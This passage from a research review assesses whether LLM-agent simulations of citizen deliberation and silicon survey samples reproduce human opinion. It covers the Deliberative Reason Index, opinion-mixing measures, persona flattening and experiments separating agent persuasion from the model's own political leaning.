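Flechtner uses a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), to test whether a group has reasoned together. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied it to 19 deliberative forums, mostly minipublics. One was a citizens' jury about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Members sorted statements about the issue, called considerations, by how far they agreed with them. One consideration was that no development should be permitted in World Heritage areas,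 and another was that the track mattered because it gave quick access to the north. A survey normally has 20 to 40 considerations. Members also gave their preferences by ranking five options for the track, from turning it into a sealed road to closing it and restoring the forest.

For every pair of members, the researcher calculates one correlation between their responses to the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. Flechtner uses Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two people's answers. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a group shares an understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice, the two correlations should be about equal, because each pair should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on the considerations.

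The index measures how far the pairs fall short of this. In Flechtner's version,

DRI = 1 − (2 / nₚ) · Σ |ρ_C − ρ_P|

where ρ_C is a pair's correlation on considerations, ρ_P is its correlation on preferences, and nₚ is the number of pairs. In other words, the DRI is one minus twice the average gap. The calculation for three people is short:

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
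| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The gaps add up to 0.7. Multiplying by 2/3 gives about 0.47, so the DRI is about 0.53.

Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1. The upper limit is right, but the index can fall below −1. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a single pair with identical considerations and opposite preferences would score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Larger groups can also score below −1. Suppose five people respond identically to every consideration, but three rank the options in one order and two in the reverse order. Six of the ten pairs then have a gap of 2 and four have no gap, so the average gap is 1.2 and the DRI is −1.4.

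Niemeyer and colleagues describe the scale differently. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on preferences along the other, and measure the point's distance from the diagonal where the two are equal. They compare a score near zero to the pattern random answers produce, and treat a strongly negative score as a hypothetical extreme in which people draw opposite conclusions from the same considerations. Real groups are unlikely to score that low, so the error about the range probably doesn't affect Flechtner's results, but −1 is not the worst possible score.

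The DRI that random answers would produce also depends on how many options people rank. Under Flechtner's formula, people who rated 30 statements and ranked five options at random would score about 0.1 on average. With ten options they would score about 0.4, because correlations between longer random rankings tend to be closer to zero. Scores from surveys with different numbers of options are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to look at the change within one group on one survey. A permutation test, such as the one in the R package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), also helps by estimating how often chance alone would produce a DRI as high as the observed one. The package offers both an original and an adjusted formula for the index, so anyone comparing published scores should check which was used.

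### Agreement on reasons without agreement on conclusions

The DRI is based on metaconsensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the decision, which doesn't require people to want the same policy. Suppose two members of an energy panel disagree about nuclear power. One thinks accidents are a greater danger than climate change, and the other thinks the reverse. If both accept that this question should decide the choice, their disagreement about reactors follows from their disagreement about risk. Their two correlations might both be −0.5, which gives a gap of zero and the best possible score for the pair.

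The two members share a view of what would count as a reason and where it would lead, though they don't agree on the reasons themselves. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of Northern Ireland, where each side can accept that the other's attachment to a British or Irish identity is a legitimate concern without sharing it. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019), a working paper on the same method, argues that disagreement can and should continue because it can push a group to take more considerations into account.

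In the opposite case, a group agrees on what to do for unrelated or incompatible reasons. Everyone might support closing the rainforest track, some to protect the reef and others to keep out tourists. Their preferences would match much better than their considerations, so the DRI would be low. Niemeyer and colleagues therefore argue that a rising DRI isn't just conformity, because the score should fall if members gave in to the majority on the policy without changing their views on the considerations. Members also answer the survey in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming.

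Five copies of the same agent, all giving the same answers, have correlations of 1 on both lists and therefore a perfect DRI, even though they had no disagreement to reconcile. A high DRI in a simulation therefore means little without a check on diversity. Flechtner treats the quality of the talk, the DRI and diversity as three tests, and regards failure on any one as enough to reject the claim that a group of agents can deliberate.

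In human groups, the DRI usually rises, as it did in 16 of the 19 forums. The rainforest jury went from −0.07 to 0.49, an unusually large gain that Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to members getting past the slogans of a polarised public campaign. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the score improved in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. The rise was greatest in forums that began with group-building, for instance by having members write their own rules for discussion. Across Flechtner's twelve assemblies, the average gain was about 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.20. A faithful simulation should therefore show modest gains in most cases and no gain in some.

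Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, say that designers should pilot the survey several times to check that its statements cover what matters, and that interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how participants see the issue. If the statements omitted a minority's main concern, the score would not reflect it for either people or agents.

### How people's opinions change

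A simulation of opinion change should also reproduce how individuals move, which averages don't show. Goyal and colleagues measure what they call opinion mixing: whether deliberation changes who is more in favour of a proposal than whom. They use Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of participants, they check whether the one who gave the higher rating before the event still gives the higher rating afterwards. Then

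τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 before a discussion. If their ratings afterwards are 3, 4, 6 and 7, the order is unchanged and τ is 1. If they are instead 7, 4, 6 and 3, five of the six pairs of people have reversed order and τ is −0.67. The average and spread can't distinguish these two outcomes because both contain the same four ratings.

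Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on rules for virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Randomly assigned control groups took the surveys without getting the briefing or joining the discussions. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, and participants had the lower τ on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and participants had the lower τ on 41 of 44 questions.

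The pattern is very consistent, but the effect is small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35% of the pairs in the 2022 control group reversed their order without any discussion. Among participants the figure was about 38%. Most of the reordering therefore came from people answering differently the second time, and the event added only two or three percentage points. Researchers who count changes of stance among agents without also re-asking agents that had no discussion are likely to overestimate the effect of discussion, as they would with people.

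The spread of opinion followed no single pattern. In 2022, disagreement (measured by the variance of the ratings) fell on 69 of 71 questions in the control group, but among participants it fell on 43 and rose on 28. In 2023 it rose on only 4 of 44. Participants who started at the extremes moved towards the middle slightly more than the controls did. A simulation would therefore be unrealistic if every discussion ended in consensus or if every discussion drove people apart.

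The transcripts from Shaping Our Future give some indication of what changes people's opinions. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, included examples or anecdotes, and introduced anything new. Where the discussion was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, opinion in the room shifted by an average of 1.6 points out of 10 in the same direction. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their points better, but novelty made no detectable difference. Participants who had said nothing on the topic also shifted, by 1.2 points. The correlation doesn't establish that the discussion caused these shifts, because the event had no control group and people who were already starting to favour a proposal may have spoken up for it.

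### Isolating the effect of other people

The comparison with a control group doesn't isolate the effect of the other participants either, because those who attended also read the briefing and heard experts. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, got closer by using random seating. Their data come from Our Budget, Our Economy, a day of meetings about the American budget deficit held in 19 cities at once in June 2010, where 2,793 people at 339 tables completed at least one of two surveys. The organisers shuffled cards with table numbers and handed them out at the door. Everyone received the same materials, but chance decided whether a person sat with mostly liberals, mostly conservatives or a mixture. If opinions changed differently depending on who else was at the table, the other people must have been the cause.

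Esterling and colleagues also had to separate persuasion from unstable survey answers. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = baseline + left–right position + view on this particular topic + noise

A change in a person's left–right position or in their views on a particular topic counts as persuasion only if it comes from contact with others. The researchers estimated left–right position from answers to several questions, such as whether to tax the rich or cut defence spending, so that a careless answer to one question would matter less. They then tested whether that position shifted according to the starting positions of the others at the table. For views on a particular topic, they tested whether people at the same table moved in the same direction by more than their left–right positions could explain.

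They found both kinds of persuasion. The more conservative a table was, the more all its members tended to shift to the right, and more liberal tables shifted their members to the left. However, conservatives surrounded by conservatives did not become especially extreme, and neither did liberals among liberals, contrary to the common finding that like-minded groups polarise. People at the same table also moved together on specific policies, regardless of ideology. Among those who found the discussion informative, liberals became more open to spending cuts and conservatives to taxing the rich. The causal findings held up in data from a 2007 meeting on health care in California.

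Esterling and colleagues did not analyse what people said, so the method relies on the assumption that tables with more conservatives heard more conservative arguments. The participants had chosen to give up a Saturday to discuss the deficit, and every table had a trained moderator, so the results may not hold for less willing people or less structured discussions.

Researchers could run the same test on agents at little cost by assigning them to rooms at random and measuring how much each agent's final stance depends on the starting stances of the others in the room. The human estimate would be the target, which agents could miss either by being too easily swayed or by ignoring one another.

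## Comparisons with opinion surveys

The agents' initial opinions in a simulated discussion determine which side starts with a majority and whether the agents disagree at all. Researchers can check these opinions without running a discussion. They give a set of personas, called a silicon sample, a survey that real people have already answered, and compare the two sets of answers.

### The first silicon samples

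Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short demographic backstories. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), they reproduced distributions of opinion from the American National Election Studies. *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of the research, reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 for vote choice but says the method failed for independents. Vote choice is a favourable test because most Americans vote for the party they identify with. A model can usually infer the vote from a persona that mentions a party, but it has no such clue for an independent.

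Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale of how warmly someone feels towards a group. The average ratings were close to those in the election survey, but individual ratings varied less than real people's. According to the overview, 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how personal characteristics relate to ratings, were wrong. Some had the wrong sign, as would happen if ratings of a group rose with age among the personas but fell with age among real people.

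Missing variation does more damage to a deliberation than to a poll that reports only averages. Five citizens who rate a proposal at 20 out of 100 and five who rate it at 80 have the same average as ten agents that all rate it at 50, but only the citizens have a disagreement to discuss. Researchers call it flattening when variation disappears within a social group, so that every pensioner, for example, gives much the same answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whose article Jang and colleagues cite as a reason for caution, warned that models standing in for human participants can both misportray and flatten identity groups.

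*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), a review of this literature, describes a further problem that Boelaert and colleagues reported in 2025. On any one topic, a model's answers lean strongly in one direction and vary little, but the direction changes unpredictably from topic to topic. A researcher therefore can't correct a silicon sample by assuming that it is, say, ten points too liberal on every topic.

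### How close models come to national opinion

Those studies used models that are now several generations old. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including some of the newest, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. If θₖ is the true share of people who choose option k, and cₖ is the model's estimate of it, the model is worth

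r = V / G

respondents, where V is the average over all questions of Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ), and G is the average of Σ (cₖ − θₖ)². G is the model's squared error. V is the squared error to expect from asking a single person, and it shrinks to V/n with n people, so a model whose error equals V/23 is worth 23 of them. On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 100 by about 5.

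| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents, older surveys |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 |
| Five small open models | 6 to 8 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| GPT-6-astra | 21 |
| Claude-Fable-5.2 | 23 |

The models may have seen some of these surveys in training. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited American study, Claude-Fable-5.2 was worth 345 respondents, far more than on any other survey programme. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended. On these questions, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, and this raised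 the figures. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, and on one collection of questions from around the world, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

Model predictions equivalent to 49 free respondents are useful to a pollster, but the errors are concentrated in a few questions. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Comparing models does little to catch these errors, because models tend to make similar ones. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement among models from several companies is therefore weak evidence that a finding is true.

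Most of these models received a description of the population and estimated what percentage would choose each option, without playing individual citizens. Simulating sixteen separate personas did not consistently improve on these estimates. A simulated deliberation still has to use personas, because it needs individual participants.

Personas did much worse in the Korean study. Jang and colleagues had 640 of them answer eight questions from two national surveys, choosing privately between two policies on each. With GPT-6-sol, the personas' support for a policy differed from the public's by 31 points on average. By Bang and colleagues' formula, that makes all 640 together worth about two respondents. Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by an average of only 9 points, because Koreans were fairly divided on most of these issues. The personas were much less divided. For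 instance, all of them preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public.

The sampling temperature might explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues surveyed the personas at a temperature of zero, where the result is unanimous even if each persona leans only slightly towards flexible work. But sampling at a temperature of one still left an average gap of 31 points, so the model's underlying probabilities were lopsided too. Restoring the original questionnaires, in which people picked a first and a second choice from as many as nine options, didn't help either. On housing, 98.8% of the personas put a dedicated supply of homes among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people. None of the other five models came closer than 23 points to the population.

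In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins against high-quality polls. Here, a digital twin is an agent that runs on a profile of one real person, unlike the models of whole communities that Novelli and colleagues propose. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and, as in Korea, made some answers look nearly universal.

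Other results are better. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025) generated 189,696 synthetic profiles and compared their answers with a probability survey in Chile. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 on questions about trust, though it varied substantially between questions. Suchecki and Florès also describe a method published by Maier and colleagues in 2025. Each persona gives its opinion of a product in free text, which software converts to a rating by comparing it with reference sentences. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90% of the reliability of a repeated human survey, and the ratings were realistically spread out. Some of the false unanimity may therefore come from forcing a model to pick an option. It is not yet known whether the method would work as well for policy questions, such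 as those about pensions.

The accuracy of simulated answers also depends heavily on how familiar the question is. Verasight, an American firm that has tested digital twins repeatedly, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the twins failing. Even so, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, the twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or more obscure questions they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in November 2026, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by a typical 8.3 points, against 6.4 for averages of real polls. That isn't a bad result for a method without interviews. But pollsters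 ask about presidents and elections every week, whereas an authority that convenes a minipublic often wants advice on something that no survey has covered, such as what to do with one old bridge.

### Differences between groups

Jang and colleagues found that personas did not reliably reproduce the differences between groups seen in human surveys. The surveys they used report results by sex and age, and in some cases by education, region or marital status. The personas differed from people by 29 points on average across these groups, and by at least 21 points in every group. A simulation that overstates every group's support by the same amount can still be useful for comparing designs, because it gets the differences between groups right, but the personas' errors were not uniform. Of 110 pairs of groups that differed in the human surveys, the personas differed in the same direction in 49,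 about what chance would produce, reversed the order in 51 and tied in 10. Among the 39 pairs where people differed by more than five points, the personas matched the direction in 14 and reversed it in 19. For example, on whether environmental policy should start with penalties or voluntary efforts, personas aged 60 and over supported penalties least of all age groups, at 32%, while people of that age supported them slightly more than people in their twenties did.

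No model got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 pairs. The models may do better elsewhere. In a later test on a Korean poll about nuclear reactors, the same models usually identified the more supportive group when the real difference was above five points.

A larger comparison, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026), used ten high-quality surveys of Americans and Canadians on subjects including health, crime, education and work. Ratto prompted three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's overall average as the estimate for every group would have been more accurate than the models' answers for each group.

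Ignoring a group's identity can give a more accurate estimate of its opinions than taking it into account. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women support a policy. The average, 50%, is off by two points for each group. A model that estimates 65% for men and 35% for women has the direction right but is off by 13 points for each. Real differences between demographic groups are often modest, so a model has to estimate them quite precisely to be more accurate than the average.

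Bang and colleagues reached a more favourable result on groups than Ratto did. In weekly American polls, their best model estimated a group's views about as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members would, while the poll's overall result was about as accurate as a survey of 15. Two differences between the studies could account for this. Bang and colleagues included groups defined by party, ideology and 2024 vote. The national average is a poor guide to these groups' views, which are discussed at length in models' training data. They also asked the model for percentages, whereas Ratto used persona prompts. Neither study shows which difference matters more. When the model also received the poll's overall result, its estimates became about as accurate as a survey of 163 group members, an example of how human data can correct a simulation.

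Researchers disagree about whether models make groups too different or too alike. The Pew twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models make groups look more alike than they are, because they preserve differences in people's circumstances but flatten or reverse differences in their attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. For example, models erased group differences in access to services but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race.

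Suchecki and Florès's experiments suggest why both happen. They gave two models profiles from the European Social Survey and calculated how much each detail influenced the answers. The models relied heavily on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed that detail, the second most influential one became the most influential on 13 of 15 questions. A model that works this way will exaggerate the differences associated with that detail and understate the others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds that models' answers change with every demographic field in the prompt, even where people who differ in that respect don't answer differently.

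The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith and colleagues single out Republicans and Black adults. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy falls substantially for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, although some people had hoped that models would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues found personas in Singapore did best for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44. This weakens the proposal to add agents to a real discussion to supply missing perspectives, because the people organisers fail to recruit are often the ones models represent worst.

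### Variation within groups

A room of personas could match every group average and still be unrealistic, because people in the same group disagree with one another. Jang and colleagues paired respondents of the same sex, age band, education and region and compared their first and second choices on the original questionnaires. Two people picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time, although each had its own life story. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, the range was 51% to 93%.

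Suchecki and Florès measured the same thing more generally. They made one agent from the profile of each of 14,000 respondents in 28 European countries. The profiles included personal values as well as country and demographics. The agents answered 15 attitude questions that the respondents had also answered. Among people, the profile explained 19% of the variation in answers. The other 81% came from things the profile leaves out, including experience, mood and careless answering. The profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the agents' answers as in people's. Repeated runs of the same agent produced only 12% as much variation as there was among people with the same profile.

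The agents' answers were closer to the average for their profile than a real person's answer usually is. This is useful for forecasting average opinion but a drawback when simulating deliberation. If a panel includes three pensioners, they need to be able to disagree about pensions and bring up quite different things from their own lives.

The agents' answers to different questions are also too closely related. The human answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions and the agents' along about five, so a few of an agent's answers reveal most of the rest. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated respondents reproduce the combinations of opinions that real people hold. For each real person, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar full set of answers. On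 two American surveys, all six models left real people without a close counterpart. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately at random in the right proportions, ignoring any connection between opinions.

This could distort the Deliberative Reason Index, which is higher for groups whose agreement on considerations matches their agreement on policies. Agents whose opinions are already so consistent might score well before deliberating, leaving less room for the improvement seen in human groups.

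### What more detail about a person adds

Builders usually respond to these problems by writing richer personas, but added detail soon stops improving average accuracy. Without any persona, GPT-6-sol's answers to the Korean questions differed from the public's by an average of 41 points. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full life story, the gap was 31. The stories did change the results on individual questions. They moved support for expanding childcare, rather than improving the curriculum, from 90% to 79%, closer to the public's 58%, but on climate technology they moved the answer far past the public's.

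The choice of details in a persona seems to matter more than the number. Suchecki and Florès cite two examples. C. Wang (2026) found that naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. In a study of the 2024 American election, Sen and colleagues (2026) got the largest and most consistent gains from attitudes such as party identification and ideology. These attitudes already partly indicate a persona's answers to many policy questions, so a persona that includes them will do well where opinion follows party lines but may be misleading on questions about a bridge or a bus route. The order of the details can matter too. When Kennedy and colleagues gave a model the same facts in the same words but in a different order, overall results moved by ten points or more in some cases.

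The best results for individuals come from letting people describe themselves. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and compared each agent's answers to the General Social Survey with those of the person it represented. People don't always repeat their own answers when they take a survey twice, so each agent's score is the share of answers it matched divided by the share the person repeated. The average score was 0.85, as *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports. An agent would get this score by matching 68% of the answers of someone who repeats 80% of them. The result is impressive because the agents had to infer survey answers from open-ended conversations about people's lives.

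According to *AI-generated survey data*, however, the interviews gave the agents no advantage in economic games, in which players make decisions about real or imaginary money rather than state their views. The interviews are also expensive, and recruiting a thousand varied citizens and listening to each for two hours is much of the work of holding a minipublic.

Digital twins in other studies have done less well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies, in which the researchers committed to an analysis in advance. Although the twins had rich data about individuals, their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.2 on average. More data restored some of the differences between people but did not reproduce their individual answers. In the European study, where the profiles were less detailed, the correlation was 0.26 to 0.28.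 A statistical model fitted to human answers would have reached 0.44 using the same profiles.

A score of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.2 are less contradictory than they look. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, an agent that always gives that answer matches 80% of them without distinguishing between them. The correlation measures only how well the agent distinguishes between people. Two hours of someone's own words probably help with that more than a list of attributes does, but the two figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to measure how much more.

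### Predicting the results of experiments

The most impressive evidence for simulated respondents concerns a different task, simulating survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text and compare their answers. The difference between the groups' answers is the treatment effect, for instance how much an article on flood damage raises support for climate spending.

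*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) covers 70 such experiments, all preregistered and carried out on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in total. GPT-4 simulated the answers of varied Americans who had seen each text, and the researchers subtracted one group's simulated answers from another's, as they would have done with people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version with 476 effects, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), reported a correlation of 0.85. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges.

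GPT-4 did well even on studies that had not been published or posted online before its training ended, so it can't simply have memorized the results. Open models performed well too. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried 15 megastudies (large projects that test many treatments side by side), with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these studies, but about the same as those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models may do better.

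The predicted effects were consistently too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an Australian researcher who discussed the results in *The Conversation*. He adds that the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. The Pew twins were especially inaccurate about Republicans, so a model can apparently predict a group's reactions well even when it predicts the group's opinions poorly.

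The earlier example of a town with equal numbers of tenants and homeowners shows how that is possible. Some people in each group now read an argument against the rent cap:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in favour, no argument | 70% | 95% |
| Homeowners in favour, no argument | 30% | 60% |
| Whole town in favour, no argument | 50% | 77.5% |
| Change after reading the argument | −6 points | −12 points |

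The agents overstate the town's support by 27.5 points. But if they overstate it for both readers and non-readers, the shared error cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's support from the other's. The remaining effect is in the right direction but twice the right size. If the agents doubled every effect in a long series of experiments, predicted and real effects would still correlate perfectly, because multiplying every effect by two doesn't change the correlation. The model would rank the treatments correctly even though its estimates of public opinion were wrong in every experiment.

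For a group's opinion there is nothing to subtract, so the full error of 25 points for tenants and 30 for homeowners remains. Individual answers are a separate problem. An agent that favours the cap on behalf of every tenant is right about 70% of them and wrong about the rest, who oppose it. Correcting the group total wouldn't fix this, because the builder still wouldn't know which tenants were opposed.

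GPT-4 was also better at average effects than at differences between effects when Cui and colleagues had it repeat 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the size or direction of an effect depends on something else, such as who is reading. Outside surveys, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used models to forecast experiments on people's real-world behaviour. The forecasts were right about 78% of the time over 276 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that their accuracy varied widely and was lower for studies about gender or outside the West.

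Experiments on the design of minipublics also measure the difference between two conditions, such as one round of discussion and several, so these results are somewhat encouraging for them. But in a survey experiment the researcher writes the text, and it is the same for people and agents. In a deliberation, much of what participants respond to comes from the other participants. If 95% of the tenant agents favour the cap, a room of them will hear hardly any objections from tenants, while a room of real tenants would hear several. The error in starting opinions then changes the treatment itself, and an extra round of discussion could affect people who still have objections to consider differently from agents that have none left.

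## Controlled experiments on why simulated opinions change

Agents in a simulated discussion often change their minds. To test whether other agents persuaded them, researchers have changed what an agent can read, write or remember and checked whether its stance still moved. In many cases, it moved just as much when the agent had no other agents to listen to.

### Drift towards the model's own leaning

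In an early experiment, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In each debate, a Republican and a Democrat talked to a third agent that was told only that it was American. Before the debate and after each round, all three privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The third agent's ratings hardly changed, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards them. On every topic except immigration, the third agent's ratings were closer to the Democrat's, so the Republican's changed much more. The partisans' ratings drifted the same way when they debated without the third agent. Even two Republicans debating each other became more moderate.

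Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an English experiment in which like-minded groups became more extreme. The contrast is weak evidence against the agents, because like-minded groups of people don't always polarise, and Esterling and colleagues found no such effect at the budget meetings.

Their fine-tuning experiment is more persuasive. An agent with a Republican persona answered 100 political questions 20 times each, and the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. The neutral agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model the training could alter. The partisan debaters also shifted. Their life stories were the same as before and only the model had changed, so the model's political leaning must have caused the shift.

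*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar drift on questions with known answers. Ten GPT-3.5 agents read each other's tweets about claims such as global warming being a conspiracy. Their opinions started evenly spread from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Across 15 false claims, the average fell from 0 to −1.33. When all ten agents began convinced that warming was a hoax, they still ended at −1.3. Agents that answered the question repeatedly without interacting also moved towards the truth.

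Telling the agents to dismiss evidence against their beliefs kept their opinions further apart. The standard deviation of opinions started at 1.49 and fell to 0.60 without this instruction, but only to 1.24 with it. The wider spread is more realistic, but the researcher imposed it through the instruction.

Later work measured the size of the drift. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds and treated each change of opinion as the sum of several pulls. Leaving out the fading of these pulls over time and a small effect of who speaks first, their model is

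change in x = α(y − x) + β(b − x) + γ(2 − x)

where x is the agent's opinion on a scale from −2 to 2, y is its partner's opinion, b is the model's own leaning on the topic, and 2 is full agreement with the statement. Suppose an agent is at −1, its partner and the model's leaning are both at 1, and α, β and γ are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The partner then moves the agent by 0.4, the model's leaning by 0.6 and the habit of agreeing by 0.3. The agent ends up at 0.3, and someone reading the transcript would probably credit the partner with the whole change.

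To separate these influences, Brockers and colleagues started the agents from many combinations of opinions and asked about each statement in both its normal and its negated form. Negating a statement reverses the model's leaning but not a habit of agreeing. In all six models they tested, the leaning explained more of the change in opinion than any other single influence. The partner mattered relatively more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the most capable of the six, but partly because agents using those models changed their opinions so little overall.

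An agent can also end up with a more extreme opinion than anyone in the group held at the start, which averaging alone cannot produce. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, saw this when groups of three agents discussed medical diagnoses. They extended an averaging model with a hidden belief that keeps pulling each agent regardless of what the others write, estimated that belief from some runs, and used it to predict another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden belief explained 44% of the variation in the unseen run, compared with about 5% for averaging. It made little difference for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions worse for gpt-oss-20b. A diagnosis has a right answer, so some of the agents' rising confidence may reflect sound reasoning. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that five agents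 with different assigned stances mostly averaged their opinions, with some pull back to where they started. The strength of the drift therefore varies with the model and probably with the question.

### Removing the other speakers

Jang and colleagues ran the most thorough controls, using six recent models and the six-agent, three-round rooms described earlier. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers could fill balanced rooms for seven questions, and on six of them the even split became a clear majority. The transcripts looked like real deliberation. By the third round, nearly every turn addressed a specific earlier point, and the average number of distinct reasons per agent rose from 2.3 to 4.1 over the discussion.

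In the sealed monologue, the same agents wrote turns and answered surveys as before, but each saw only its own earlier turns. The table gives the average number of agents, out of six, that chose the first position after three rounds with GPT-6-sol. Every room started with three agents in that position.

| First position against second | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
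| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation or renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Looser loan limits or special housing provisions | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Majorities were almost the same in monologues as in discussions, even though agents in the monologues read nothing from one another. For five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent per room, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. For Qwen-3.8-flash, it could be as large as 0.68 of an agent. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in discussions and 39% to 44% in monologues.

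Writing about the question was enough to move a room of agents to one side, and unstable survey answers can't explain that shift. When Jang and colleagues repeated the survey without letting the agents write anything, 16% of the answers changed, but the changes largely cancelled out and the rooms stayed near an even split.

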